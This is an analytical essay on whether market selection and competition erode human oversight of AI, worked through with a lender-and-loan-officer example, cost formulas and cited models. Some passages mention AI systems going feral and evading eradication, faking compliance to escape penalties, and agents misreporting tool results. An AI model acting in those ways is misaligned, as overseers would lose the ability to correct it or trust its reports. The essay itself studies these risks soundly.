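- **Variation.** Individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many different AI systems, because companies and armies want them for different purposes.
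- **Inheritance**, which Hendrycks calls retention. New versions resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse designs, data and code, and the resemblance need not be exact.
- **Differential success.** Some variants spread more than others. People will copy AI systems that are useful or cheap, and also ones that merely seem useful or are hard to switch off.

Hendrycks concludes that selection will tend to favour "selfish" AI systems, meaning systems that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. He adds that the number of generations matters rather than the number of years, and that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. He acknowledges that the three conditions establish only that selection occurs. Its strength depends on how much the systems vary, how fast they adapt and how hard their makers compete.

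Organisations that use AI meet the same conditions. Some lenders have loan officers and others don't, most keep last year's procedures, and some grow faster than others. But inheritance is much weaker among organisations, because a board can change its procedures at any time. Faster AI generations also do not by themselves speed up the rounds of competition between lenders.

Selection can therefore act on AI systems without affecting oversight, or on oversight without affecting the systems. One lender might replace its scoring system twice a year but always let a loan officer overrule it, while another might use the same perfectly obedient system for decades but dismiss every officer in the first year. The two processes are linked when buyers prefer AI that needs little supervision. Hendrycks expects developers to copy the systems that reach their goals with the least human intervention,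 and such systems make it easier for users to do without overseers.

In Hendrycks's scenario, people at first check the AI's work carefully. After months or years in which it needs no correction, companies remove the checks to save money. Their managers choose to do this deliberately, before they have lost anything. Only afterwards do the few companies that keep the checks lose to their competitors and get eliminated.

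The economist Tyler Cowen found Hendrycks's argument too loose. In the April 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked why Hendrycks had built no formal model when biology and economics have many. He wanted any such model to account for people reproducing and recommending the AI systems that please them, at least early on. He also wanted it to include people's ability to use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results, and to stop investing in systems that shirk.

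Researchers have since built several models. Lo and Zhao list two from 2026, one by Harris on AI systems that design themselves and one by Chakraborty on populations of humans and AI that benefit each other. They also cite a model of developers competing under safety regulation by Han and colleagues, which dates from 2020 and so predates the challenge. Their own coevolution model comes close to Cowen's first request. Serving people costs an aligned system a fraction c of its resources, but people prefer to restore such systems after a failure that hits every copy at once. If people offer no other reward, the share of aligned behaviour that grows fastest is

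q/c − (1 − q)·(1 − a + k)/(2a − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it exceeds one. Here q is the chance of a failure in each generation, and a is the probability that people help an aligned system and pass over one that serves only itself. The last term, k, is the AI's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it.

With q at 0.02, c at 0.05, perfect judgement and no self-restoration, selection favours 40% aligned behaviour. If people judge correctly 90% of the time, the figure drops to 28%, and below about 78% accuracy it is zero. Even with perfect judgement, it is zero once AI can restore itself about 41% as well as people can. Rewards in normal times can make selection favour full alignment, provided the reward, multiplied by 2a − 1, covers the cost of serving people.

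So Cowen was right that people's preferences can change the outcome, but only if those preferences are accurate and AI continues to need people. His second idea also depends on accurate judgment. When Lo and Zhao add penalties for systems that people judge to be self-serving, weak penalties fail to deter them, while very strong ones can make faking compliance or evading control more profitable than complying.

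### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a more basic objection to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders decided which dogs reproduced, and many breeds became meek and obedient, the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts for AI. They argue that wild animals are selfish because of blind selection, in which nobody with foresight chooses which animals reproduce. Today people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and they usually try to weed out deceitful ones.

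Boudry and Friederich add that AI developers constantly borrow ideas from one another, whereas most animals and plants inherit traits mainly from their parents. Borrowing mixes the lines of descent, and AI designs also change in large, planned leaps. Both make the process less like natural selection in the wild, but they do not make it slower, since borrowing is a form of imitation.

Boudry and Friederich concede to Hendrycks that selection could produce dangerous, power-seeking machines if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power or money. In a later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry thinks it plausible that AI systems will go feral at some point, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning for good. He also accepts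 a warning from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels that imperfect attempts to eradicate such systems would favour the ones best at evading eradication. A longer transition gives AI systems more chances to escape, but also gives people more time to build defences.

The comparison with domestication is a strong answer to Hendrycks's argument about selfish machines. It gives much less reassurance about human oversight, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want, as Boudry and Friederich say of dogs. A lender wants a scoring system that is accurate, obedient and cheap to run. If developers breed exactly that, the lender has less reason to pay someone to watch it, and even a careful board could think it sensible to dismiss the loan officers.

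### Choosers under competitive pressure

Breeders do not choose freely either. Hendrycks argues that people who select AI systems mostly pick what keeps them competitive, so the pressure on them also shapes the systems. Boudry replies that selection by many people with different tastes is still not blind, and that diverse tastes make it less likely that all AI will evolve in the same direction. This is plausible for tastes but less so for costs, because nearly every lender would like lower costs.

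Suppose two lenders each earn 10 if both keep their officers and 9 if neither does. If only one drops them, it earns 12 and the other earns 6. Both boards can see that they would earn less if both dropped oversight than if both kept it, but also that each earns more by dropping its officers whatever the other does. So both drop them, and better foresight only makes them do it sooner. Hendrycks gives a harsher version, in which military leaders estimate a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but expect certain defeat if they hold back while the enemy does not. They may knowingly accept the 10% risk.

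In Lo and Zhao's coevolution model, the same problem arises among the people who reward good AI. Judging which systems deserve help takes effort, but everyone benefits from better-behaved AI, including people who made no effort. If everyone shares the benefits equally, selection favours those who don't bother. If careful people also gain something for themselves, the habit can survive, but only when enough people already have it. When fewer people are careful, AI becomes less aligned, which gives the remaining careful people less reason to continue. Competition can therefore remove deliberate choice itself, because choosing carefully takes effort.

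Aviation shows that competition need not erode safety. Boudry and Friederich note that flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy. Borrowers, by contrast, can easily compare interest rates but can hardly tell whether a loan officer had the power to refuse the machine's answer. Foresight protects oversight when a careful lender gains from its care or when lenders can bind one another to the same rule, but understanding the danger is not enough by itself.

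In practice it is hard to tell which of the three processes is at work. Bagg, in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, accepts that the logic of selection remains relevant to society even though people have foresight, but doubts that Darwinian methods tell social scientists much that other methods could not. Too many pressures act on any practice at once, and researchers can seldom run controlled experiments. If the share of lending under human oversight fell from 90% to 40%, for example, imitation and deliberate choice would explain the fall about equally well. Board minutes and interviews would distinguish the two better than any growth formula, and would also show whether managers felt they had a choice.

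### Competition between groups

Oversight might benefit a whole industry or country even if it puts each organisation that keeps it at a disadvantage, and these groups also compete with each other. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models a similar conflict in creative work. Some people use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but producing most of the work themselves. Others use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the work.

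In each generation, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person around. Learners usually fall short of that person by an amount α, but their results vary with a spread β, so a few do better. Using AI as a complement or as a substitute reduces both α and β. In one comparison, complement use cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitute use halves both. For the bell-like curve in this model, average skill after learning is the best person's skill minus α plus about 0.58β. With these numbers, substitution gives the higher average whenever α is more than about 0.87 times β, as it would be in work that is hard to learn and where results vary little.

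People then copy the AI habits of those who are more skilled than they are. In a fully mixed population, a few substitute users can spread among complement users and eventually replace them all. The complement users' greater variety produces exceptional performers, and the substitute users learn from these performers while adding little variety of their own. When Zhong and colleagues simulated the two habits in separate populations, the substitute population led at first, but the complement population overtook it after 18 generations.

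Boundaries between groups can therefore reverse the result. Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups, one without AI and two in which 10% began with one or the other habit. When people met members of their own group with probability 0.85, complement use spread until it dominated all three groups. Without boundaries, substitute use took over. In 100 runs at each of many boundary strengths, complement use spread reliably only at strengths above about 0.9. With weaker boundaries, it sometimes rose by chance, but substitute users later invaded.

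Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model has little direct empirical support, and it concerns skill, not the authority to stop a decision. If human oversight works similarly, the groups might be national lending markets with their own rules. A country that kept its loan officers would have to gain something as a country, such as fewer bad loans, and its lenders would have to be shielded from cheaper foreign ones until that gain became visible. In the simulation this took 18 generations. A short transition could end while dropping oversight still looked better everywhere. A long one would give the protected country time to pull ahead and others time to copy it, but if the protection was incomplete, it would also give the cheaper practice time to enter that country.

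## Whether human decision roles stay costly

Human oversight may not slow an organisation's growth, although the calculations so far assume that it does. A loan officer who catches enough of a scoring system's mistakes saves the lender more than the role costs, and competition then favours lenders that employ one. The objection to long transitions holds only if the officer's role becomes costly at some point and stays costly for years, whatever lenders do to make it cheaper.

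### Delay, wages and errors

For one loan application, the net cost of having an officer review the system's decision is

C = w + d + L·[(1 − a)·f − a·c]

Here w is the officer's pay for the time the review takes, and d is the business the lender loses because applicants have to wait. L is the loss from a wrong decision, assumed for simplicity to be the same whether the lender grants a bad loan or refuses a good one. The system is wrong with probability a. The officer corrects a wrong decision with probability c and overrules a right one with probability f.

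Suppose a review costs $30 in pay and $10 in lost business, and a wrong decision costs $2,000. The officer corrects 60% of the system's mistakes but also overturns 3% of its correct decisions.

| System's error rate (illustration) | Saved by corrections | Lost by wrong overrulings | Pay and delay | Net cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $240 | $48 | $40 | −$152 |
| 8% | $96 | $55 | $40 | −$1 |
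| 5% | $60 | $57 | $40 | $37 |
| 1% | $12 | $59 | $40 | $87 |

The officer performs equally well in every row. The cost turns positive when the system's error rate falls to just below 8%, because the officer then has fewer mistakes to find and more correct decisions to change wrongly.

Even if the officer worked instantly and for free, review would make decisions worse on average once the system's error rate fell below about 4.8%, where a/(1 − a) equals f/c. For review to help below that rate, the officer would have to get better at telling the system's mistakes from its correct decisions, perhaps by overruling it only when very sure. An officer who corrected 30% of mistakes and overturned only 0.3% of correct decisions would improve accuracy at any error rate above about 1%.

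The lender can also choose which files to review. Suppose the system errs on 1% of applications, but the 2% it rates as least certain contain 40% of its mistakes. One in five of those decisions is wrong, as in the first row of the table, so each review saves a net $152, whereas reviewing every application would lose $87 a file. Selective review is probably the best hope for cheap oversight, but it fails if the system makes its mistakes with high confidence, and there are fewer files worth reviewing as the system improves.

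The officer's pay becomes a larger share of the cost of a decision as other costs fall. If the cost of the system's analysis falls from $20 a file to 20 cents, the officer's $30 review goes from 60% of the total to 99%. Borrowers may hardly notice that $30 on a large loan, though. It is 0.06% of a $50,000 loan but 6% of a $500 one, so the pressure to drop officers is far stronger for small loans.

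The cost of delay depends on how fast rivals decide. A lender that takes two days loses no business when everyone else takes a week, but loses a great deal when they answer in two minutes. The volume of decisions grows too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *oversight saturation* for cases where AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, act faster and in greater numbers than people can review. Reviewers start to trust the output, approve it by reflex and may eventually lose the knowledge needed to judge it. All this can happen long before any failure gets through.

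Referring more decisions to people can make outcomes less safe if reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds this in a model that uses real scored data but no human subjects. For illustration, suppose agents take 1,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful. A reviewer who checks the 50 riskiest sees 12 of the harmful ones and catches 80% of them, or about ten. A reviewer who checks 400 sees 19 of the harmful ones but is tired and catches only 40%, or about eight.

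An organisation that needs faster decisions can change the kind of oversight instead of dropping it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish between auditing finished work, monitoring work in real time, and steering it. Auditing doesn't delay decisions, so a lender whose rivals answer in minutes has good reason to move its officers from approving loans to checking them afterwards. The officers can still understand decisions and change the rules for later ones, but they can no longer stop a loan from being paid out.

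### Tests of people and AI

AI error rates on exam questions have fallen quickly. Human experts score about 65% on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), the best GPT-4 baseline scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%.

Suppose an expert and a model answer the same questions independently, and consider only the questions that exactly one of them gets right. With the 2023 scores, the expert is right about three times as often as the model on these questions. With the 2026 scores, the model is right more than eight times as often as the expert. Letting the expert overrule the model whenever they disagreed would therefore have improved accuracy in 2023 but would greatly reduce it now.

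Real experts and models tend to find the same questions hard, so their errors are not independent. Loan files also differ from exams. An officer may know something that isn't in the file, such as that the applicant's biggest customer has just gone bankrupt, and people can sometimes recognise a bad answer without being able to produce a good one. So a lender can't infer from these scores whether an officer and the system together beat the system alone. It would have to test officers, the system and both together on comparable files, then wait to see which loans went bad. But the balance of expertise reversed within about three years, which is short even for a fast transition.

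Ordinary work may take longer. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) describes a projection that AI will reach success rates of 80–95% by 2029 on most of the tasks studied, at a minimally sufficient quality. The corresponding error rates of 5–20% fall on both sides of the break-even point in the table. If the table's illustrative costs were typical, human review in 2029 would still be worth its cost in some jobs but would already cost more than it saves in others.

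### What companies do

Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, studied more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. According to MIT Sloan, the research team interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025. Where companies introduced generative AI, workers tended to move from doing a task to supervising it. For example, some customer service staff stopped talking to customers and began overseeing a chatbot that did. Armstrong and Shah compare them to machinists who once worked a mill by hand and now oversee one that runs a program.

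The AI projects studied had no consistent effect on the skill that jobs required. Some tools let novices do work that used to take experience, while others required at least as much expertise from the people supervising them as before. Employers had considerable freedom to choose between these outcomes. The most mature projects often depended on feedback from experts close to the work, which suggests that early on, human judgement makes AI more useful rather than less competitive.

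However, these were early experiments, mostly at large companies. The study shows that supervisory roles appear when a company adopts AI, but it ended too soon to show whether they last once the AI needs less supervision. Some of the new jobs consisted of tediously checking generated text, and a manager looking for savings would probably cut those first.

Software companies have gone further. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by spring 2026, and that human developers review this code. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

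These figures are compatible, because someone who decides what a program should do and rejects two drafts has steered the change without writing any code. People can apparently give up most of the work and still direct it, at least for a while. But "steer or contribute" could mean anything from catching a disastrous error to typing a one-sentence request, so the 88% is an upper limit on how often human judgement made a difference.

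Other organisations are already dropping reviews. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports survey results from the software company JumpCloud. In six months, the share of organisations that required a person to review high-risk AI actions in advance fell from 40% to 25%, while the share that let AI take such actions without any human involvement rose from 11% to 26%. JumpCloud sells tools for controlling IT systems, so it benefits from alarming numbers, and the two surveys may have reached different organisations.

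If the figures are right, the odds that an organisation required review halved in six months. Growth differences alone could cause that only if s were about 1.4 per year, and no plausible advantage from dropping review is that large. Most of the fall must come from managers changing their policies, either by imitation or by deliberate choice. They may have done so because review was no longer worthwhile, or only because it was tedious.

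### Whether markets reward control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to want control over their AI for commercial reasons. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using, and that a growing share of human work will be specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

This argument is stronger for long tasks than for single decisions. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a twenty-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that agents sometimes invent tools or misreport what a tool returned, and that such errors spread through the rest of the plan. Developers cannot list every possible failure in advance, and testing many-step behaviour is too expensive for most users of agents to do thoroughly. A company whose agent deletes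 its customer records bears much of the loss itself, so it has a reason to pay for supervision even if no regulator requires it. It may also value people as insurance against rare disasters.

But the benefit of supervision shrinks quickly as reliability rises. At 99% reliability per step, the twenty-step task succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. Supervisors could still be needed if companies respond by giving the agent longer tasks. At 99.9% per step, a 200-step task again succeeds only 82% of the time. People can therefore stay useful for years while the tasks they supervise keep changing, which may partly explain why so many of DeepMind's code changes still involve a person.

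While this lasts, a longer transition gives people more years in which their judgement is worth paying for. This cannot outlast the transition, because few harder tasks remain for people to supervise by its end. A longer transition also keeps tasks that AI has already mastered under competitive pressure for longer.

Markets also reward reliable results whether people or software secure them. A lender can limit how much its system may lend in a day, have a second system check the first, or keep records that let it undo mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks wherever no judgement is needed, and discuss "guardian agents" that would alert human overseers whose attention is slipping. As such tools improve, the cheapest well-controlled lender may be one without officers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives good reason to expect companies to avoid reckless automation,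 but much less reason to expect them to keep people in decisions once other controls work equally well.

Buyers also don't always want what keeps them in charge. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude for signs that users might adopt false beliefs or hand over personal judgements and decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe signs got more approval than average. Some users sent messages the AI had written for them and later regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. Private chats about relationships are a poor guide to how banks buy software, but they show that customers can give higher ratings to a product that weakens their judgement.

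### Roles that are hard to restore

Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to expect a ratchet, in which each step away from oversight makes it harder to return. A lender that went a few years without its officers might then suffer lasting harm, because it could not simply rehire them when review became worthwhile again. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which argues that operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are least prepared for the emergencies that still need them.

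With AI agents, the decline can start while the officer is still in the job. Someone who approves hundreds of requests stops reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece from the software vendor Unless, calls the permission prompt "a queue people learn to clear". Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passed automated tests. Newcomers who use AI from their first day may never learn the job well enough to judge the AI's work.

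Training could reinforce the decline. Developers often use human approval as a sign that a system did well. If tired reviewers approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries, training on those approvals can produce systems that write more such summaries, which make careful review less likely. Mitchell and colleagues infer that this loop is possible from how developers train AI, but do not claim to have observed the whole cycle.

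Meanwhile, the organisation adapts to the officer's absence. A lender that no longer needs officers will stop producing files that a person can read and may promise car dealers an answer within two minutes. To bring back human review, it would have to recruit and train people, rebuild its software and break that promise.

Such costs create a range of savings in which a lender would keep the officers it has but would not bring them back if it had none. Suppose restoring review costs $1 million, and a new generation of AI makes mistakes that officers can catch until the next generation arrives. A lender that still has its officers keeps them if they save any money after pay and delay. In a five-year transition with ten generations, each generation lasts six months, so a lender without officers brings them back only if they would save more than $2 million a year. In a thirty-year transition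 with ten generations, each lasts three years, and savings of about $330,000 a year are enough.

A slow transition makes it easier to reverse a recent mistake, because a restored role has longer to repay its cost. But it makes an old mistake harder to reverse, because the $1 million cost rises as the dismissed officers reach retirement age. If officers have thirty-year careers and their ages are evenly spread, about five sixths of them are still of working age five years after the lender dismisses them, and none are after thirty years.

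Organisations can slow the decay. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's, grouping related actions into one review, planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them, and rotating people between tasks. They also want people to regularly do the underlying work without AI. If a loan officer spends one day in ten assessing loans unaided, the pay cost of each remaining review rises by about 11%, from $30 to $33. The extra $3 is small next to a $2,000 mistake, but it appears in this year's accounts and the loss of skill does not. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much.

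How far the decay will go is uncertain. Evidence on older kinds of automation goes back decades, but for AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' own accounts and on early research, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Nobody has followed the overseers of AI agents for ten years, let alone thirty. Armstrong and Shah note that airline pilots and nuclear plant operators also supervise automated systems, in jobs widely considered interesting and well paid. Decay therefore seems to depend heavily on how employers design the job.

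People may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a complicated plan is already under way. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust, but this argument is much weaker if the transition takes thirty years rather than five.

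### Delegating the work and keeping authority

People's power to redirect or stop AI may be better to defend than their review of each decision. A bank could hand all the work to AI and keep a few people with that power. If it runs 10,000 AI agents at $1,000 a month each, a person who costs $5,000 a month adds only 0.05% to the bill. Delays and mistaken interventions also cost little if that person rarely steps in.

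*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives the general form of this idea. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with its own goals could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one. The people would gain a similar amount of *flexible influence*, meaning wealth and power they can later use for whatever they decide they want. They don't need to be as clever as the rival AI, because they have an AI of their own. The bank's owners would tell their AI to make money as effectively as any competitor and to keep them in control of the bank and its profits.

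Two banks could then behave identically in the market and differ only in who decides what happens to the proceeds. The selection coefficient against final human authority would be close to zero, and a thirty-year transition would erode that authority no more than a five-year one. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggested that this is better understood as a goal for researchers to achieve than as an assumption. Christiano agreed that the research goal could use a better name.

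*Decoupling deliberation from competition*, also by Christiano, describes what people might do with such an arrangement. Deliberation means working out what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition means making money, running campaigns and fighting wars, and it pushes people to delegate to whatever AI is available first. Stopping all competition while people deliberate would mean halting even economic development that might later give somebody an advantage. Christiano instead proposes that AI systems compete on people's behalf and keep them safe while people think at their own pace. A bank's board could then spend five years deciding what the bank is for without losing customers.

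Christiano sees several weaknesses in the plan. Persuasion is part of deliberation but also a way to compete, so rivals can manipulate people while they deliberate. Negotiations may also continue until one side has clearly won and no longer needs to compromise. The parties would have done better to agree early, when neither knew who would win. A slower transition helps because the competition takes longer to produce a winner, while people negotiate at about the same speed.

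Competition also corrects bad reasoning, because people who reason badly tend to lose influence. A comment on the post contrasts an optimistic view, in which a few people go wrong and competition weeds them out, with a pessimistic one, in which nearly everyone goes wrong and only competition makes progress possible. If the pessimistic view is right, a board shielded from competition for five years might end up with worse ideas than it started with.

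### Whether correctable AI can keep up

Wei Dai's main objection is that an AI that stays correctable will lose to one that does not. People make mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid, and a correctable AI goes along with them. For example, it might refuse to expand because its owners are nervous, while a rival with no owners expands. The owners may also be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it.

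Christiano replied that owners could ask their AI for influence they can use later and let it choose how to get it, without giving narrow orders. Their AI would learn from a still more capable AI that knows everything rivals know about which resources are useful. The owners' AI would follow what they would prefer on reflection, which may differ from what they would say now. Wei Dai suspected Christiano of using "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that the AI is safe and broadly when arguing that it is competitive. Christiano denied hiding a problem but accepted that the term was confusing, and another commenter, riceissa, listed six things it could mean.

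One distinction from that exchange matters a great deal for human oversight. A person may understand the reasons for a decision, or may only be able to run a procedure, with help from other AI systems, that judges whether the decision is good. If the bank's owners rely on an AI's estimate of what they would approve after ideal reflection, they might get excellent decisions without making the bank less competitive. But if they can't follow the reasoning, they have little chance of noticing that the estimate is wrong, so they lack human oversight in the full sense even if the bank behaves well.

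If the owners insist on understanding every decision, they again face the competitive disadvantage that worries Wei Dai. They could compromise by insisting on it only for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as merging with a rival or letting the AI design its own successor. A few weeks' delay on two such decisions a year would cost most banks very little. In a war, the irreversible decisions may also be the urgent ones, and a delay that long could mean defeat.

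### A one-off cost or a yearly one

Commenters on Kulveit and colleagues' paper debated a simpler model with two teams, each made up of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B tells its AI to do the same while making sure its people stay in charge. The more powerful team survives. The commenter who proposed the model expected Team A to win, with its people no longer in charge.

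A critic asked why only one team could survive and why B's condition should put it at much of a disadvantage. If AI reliably does what people intend, B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does. It only has to let people decide how that power is eventually used and set aside a tiny share of its resources to keep them alive.

If AI is not yet that reliable, B has to spend time making it so. Suppose either team may be up to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely, and B spends an extra month on safety work that has an even chance of succeeding. B then finishes first in a third of cases. It wins with its people in charge in a sixth of cases, compared with half if the AI had already been reliable, which is a serious but one-time loss.

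The other side replied that human oversight keeps putting careful teams at a disadvantage. Even if developers know how to build trustworthy AI, checking that a particular system is trustworthy may remain very expensive, and a team that skips the check will get ahead. For example, an AI might offer its owners a successor that would beat all rivals and has a 90% chance of being safe, and some owners would accept.

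The effect of a longer transition depends largely on whether team B loses power once or grows more slowly every year. Suppose both teams start with equal power. A single 10% loss reduces B's share from 50% to about 47%, whether the transition lasts five years or thirty. If B's yearly growth rate is instead 0.10 lower than the other team's, its share falls to 38% after five years and to 5% after thirty.

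The burden of oversight could also recur with each new generation of AI instead of each year. If ten generations separate today's systems from the end of the transition and each check takes a month, B loses ten months. That is a sixth of a five-year transition but less than 3% of a thirty-year one, so caution would put B at a greater disadvantage in a short transition. Safety checks on new models probably recur this way, at least in part. Continuous monitoring of models in use is closer to a yearly burden.

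Even if people keep final authority, very few of them may hold it. Shareholders and directors want to keep their own power and will tend to vote for arrangements that preserve it, so there is good reason to doubt that competition would leave nobody in charge, although many shareholders already have little idea what their companies do. But shareholders and directors protecting their own power does not protect loan officers, borrowers or most citizens.

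### When goals are a handicap

An AI that serves its owners perfectly can still lose to competitors because of what its owners want. Owners who won't lie to borrowers, who spend money on protecting people, or who stop to think before acting are at a disadvantage against a less scrupulous rival. If they copied the rival's strategy, they would give up some of the things they wanted influence for.

The two lenders who both lose by dropping their officers could agree to keep them. An organisation that wants growth for its own sake would not make such an agreement, because it would rather use its resources to grow than for anything else. The remaining option is to stop such organisations from forming or getting large, but that requires a powerful authority, which might itself end most people's influence.

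Over a transition of a few decades, this handicap is probably less urgent than the cost of reviewing decisions. Organisations that want only growth are rare, because most owners want profits to spend. If such organisations began with one ten-thousandth of an economy's resources and grew 0.10 a year faster than the rest, they would need at least 92 years on average to catch up. This could happen sooner if investors pushed other companies to behave the same way.

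## How strongly markets weed out firms

The objection to long transitions depends on how quickly competition takes customers and capital away from firms with high costs. Such firms survive in almost every industry. A lender whose loan officers cost more than they save, for example, may stay in business for thirty years. Economists have argued about how quickly competition removes these firms since the 1950s, and were later able to check their claims against records of individual factories.

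### The market-selection hypothesis

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that markets select for profitable firms. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. None of them needs to know where the stations are, but before long every car still moving is on that road. Firms that happen to do something profitable survive in the same way, and others copy them. An economist can then predict what an industry will look like without assuming that any manager found the best plan.

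Milton Friedman went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), arguing that firms whose decisions come close to maximising profit gain the resources to expand, even if their managers decide by habit or guesswork. Other firms lose resources and survive only if outsiders keep supplying more. He concluded that economists can treat the survivors as if they had maximised profit, an argument known as the *market-selection hypothesis*.

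In Alchian's version, firms need only make a profit to survive, so a lender that earns 3% with loan officers can stay in business alongside a rival that earns 5% without them. In Friedman's version, the lender with loan officers eventually fails. Neither economist estimated how long this takes, which is needed to compare a five-year transition with a thirty-year one.

Sidney Winter's *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) examined what must be true for Friedman's conclusion to follow. Firms have to keep doing whatever made them profitable. If a lender grows because it had few officers in a good year, then hires twenty more, its growth spreads a practice that didn't make it profitable. Profitable firms also have to expand instead of paying everything out to shareholders. Some firm must already have tried the best practice, because competition can only spread practices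 that exist. Conditions also have to stay the same long enough for differences in growth to matter.

AI makes the first of these conditions easier to meet. A lender that uses software to make its decisions can make them in exactly the same way at every new branch, which it could never do with people. But rapid progress in AI makes a stable environment less likely, at least in a fast transition.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Winter replaced profit maximisation with routines, the established ways in which a firm does things. In their theory, a firm looks for better routines mainly when its profits fall below a level it considers satisfactory. A lender that earns 8% and is content with 6% might leave its officers alone for decades. If rivals without officers then push interest rates down until it earns only 5%, it starts to look for savings, and the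 officers' pay is an obvious one. On this theory, competition can continue for years with little effect on oversight before most of the loss comes at once.

### Productivity gaps that last

Firms in the same industry differ far more in efficiency than they would if selection were fast and thorough. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports on plants in more than 400 narrowly defined US manufacturing industries. In the average industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made about 1.9 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found gaps of more than five to one in China and India. A plant also typically keeps 60–80% of its advantage a year later.

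Market selection must be weak. If a plant's growth rose one for one with its productivity, high-productivity plants would grow 0.65 log points a year faster than low-productivity ones. Starting from equal size, they would be about 26 times as large after five years. Plants in ordinary industries do not diverge this quickly, so either productivity affects growth much less than one for one, or productivity advantages fade before they have much effect on size.

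Part of the explanation is that markets reward profit, which is not the same as efficiency. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated the two using census records from 1977 to 1997 that gave both quantities and prices for eleven nearly uniform products, including ready-mixed concrete, white bread and block ice. More efficient plants tended to charge less, and a plant's survival depended more on demand for its product than on its physical efficiency. Borrowers who like being able to appeal to a person could therefore keep a lender in business even if its unit costs were above average.

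In the same study, new plants were slightly more efficient than established ones but charged lower prices, so the usual revenue-based measures understated their advantage. A lender without officers that undercuts its competitors might similarly look unremarkable in its first accounts.

Evidence on growth is even less favourable to the market-selection hypothesis. In *Corporate Performances and Market Selection* (2010), Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues followed manufacturing firms in France and Italy. More productive firms were usually more profitable, but they grew hardly any faster than the rest. In a later comparison of France, Germany, Britain and the United States, Dosi and other co-authors found that changes in a firm's productivity explained its growth better than its productivity relative to competitors did. If the same holds for oversight, a lender that dismisses its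 officers gains some market share soon afterwards and then stops gaining, however long the transition lasts.

### From a productivity gap to a selection coefficient

Turning a productivity gap into a selection coefficient requires one more number, b, which is the extra yearly growth that comes with each unit of extra productivity. Then

s = b × (gap in logarithmic productivity)

The table uses two assumed values of b. A firm that is 10% more productive grows 1 percentage point a year faster under the lower value and 3 points faster under the higher. The results of Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues suggest that the lower value is more realistic, though perhaps still too high. Ryan Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues found that American businesses responded less to differences in productivity in the 2000s than in the 1980s.

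| Gap caused by oversight (illustration) | b | s | Overseen share after 5 years, from 90% | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | just under 90% | 87% |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 89% | 79% |
| 0.65, as between top and bottom plants | 0.1 | 0.065 | 87% | 56% |
| 0.65, as between top and bottom plants | 0.3 | 0.195 | 77% | 3% |

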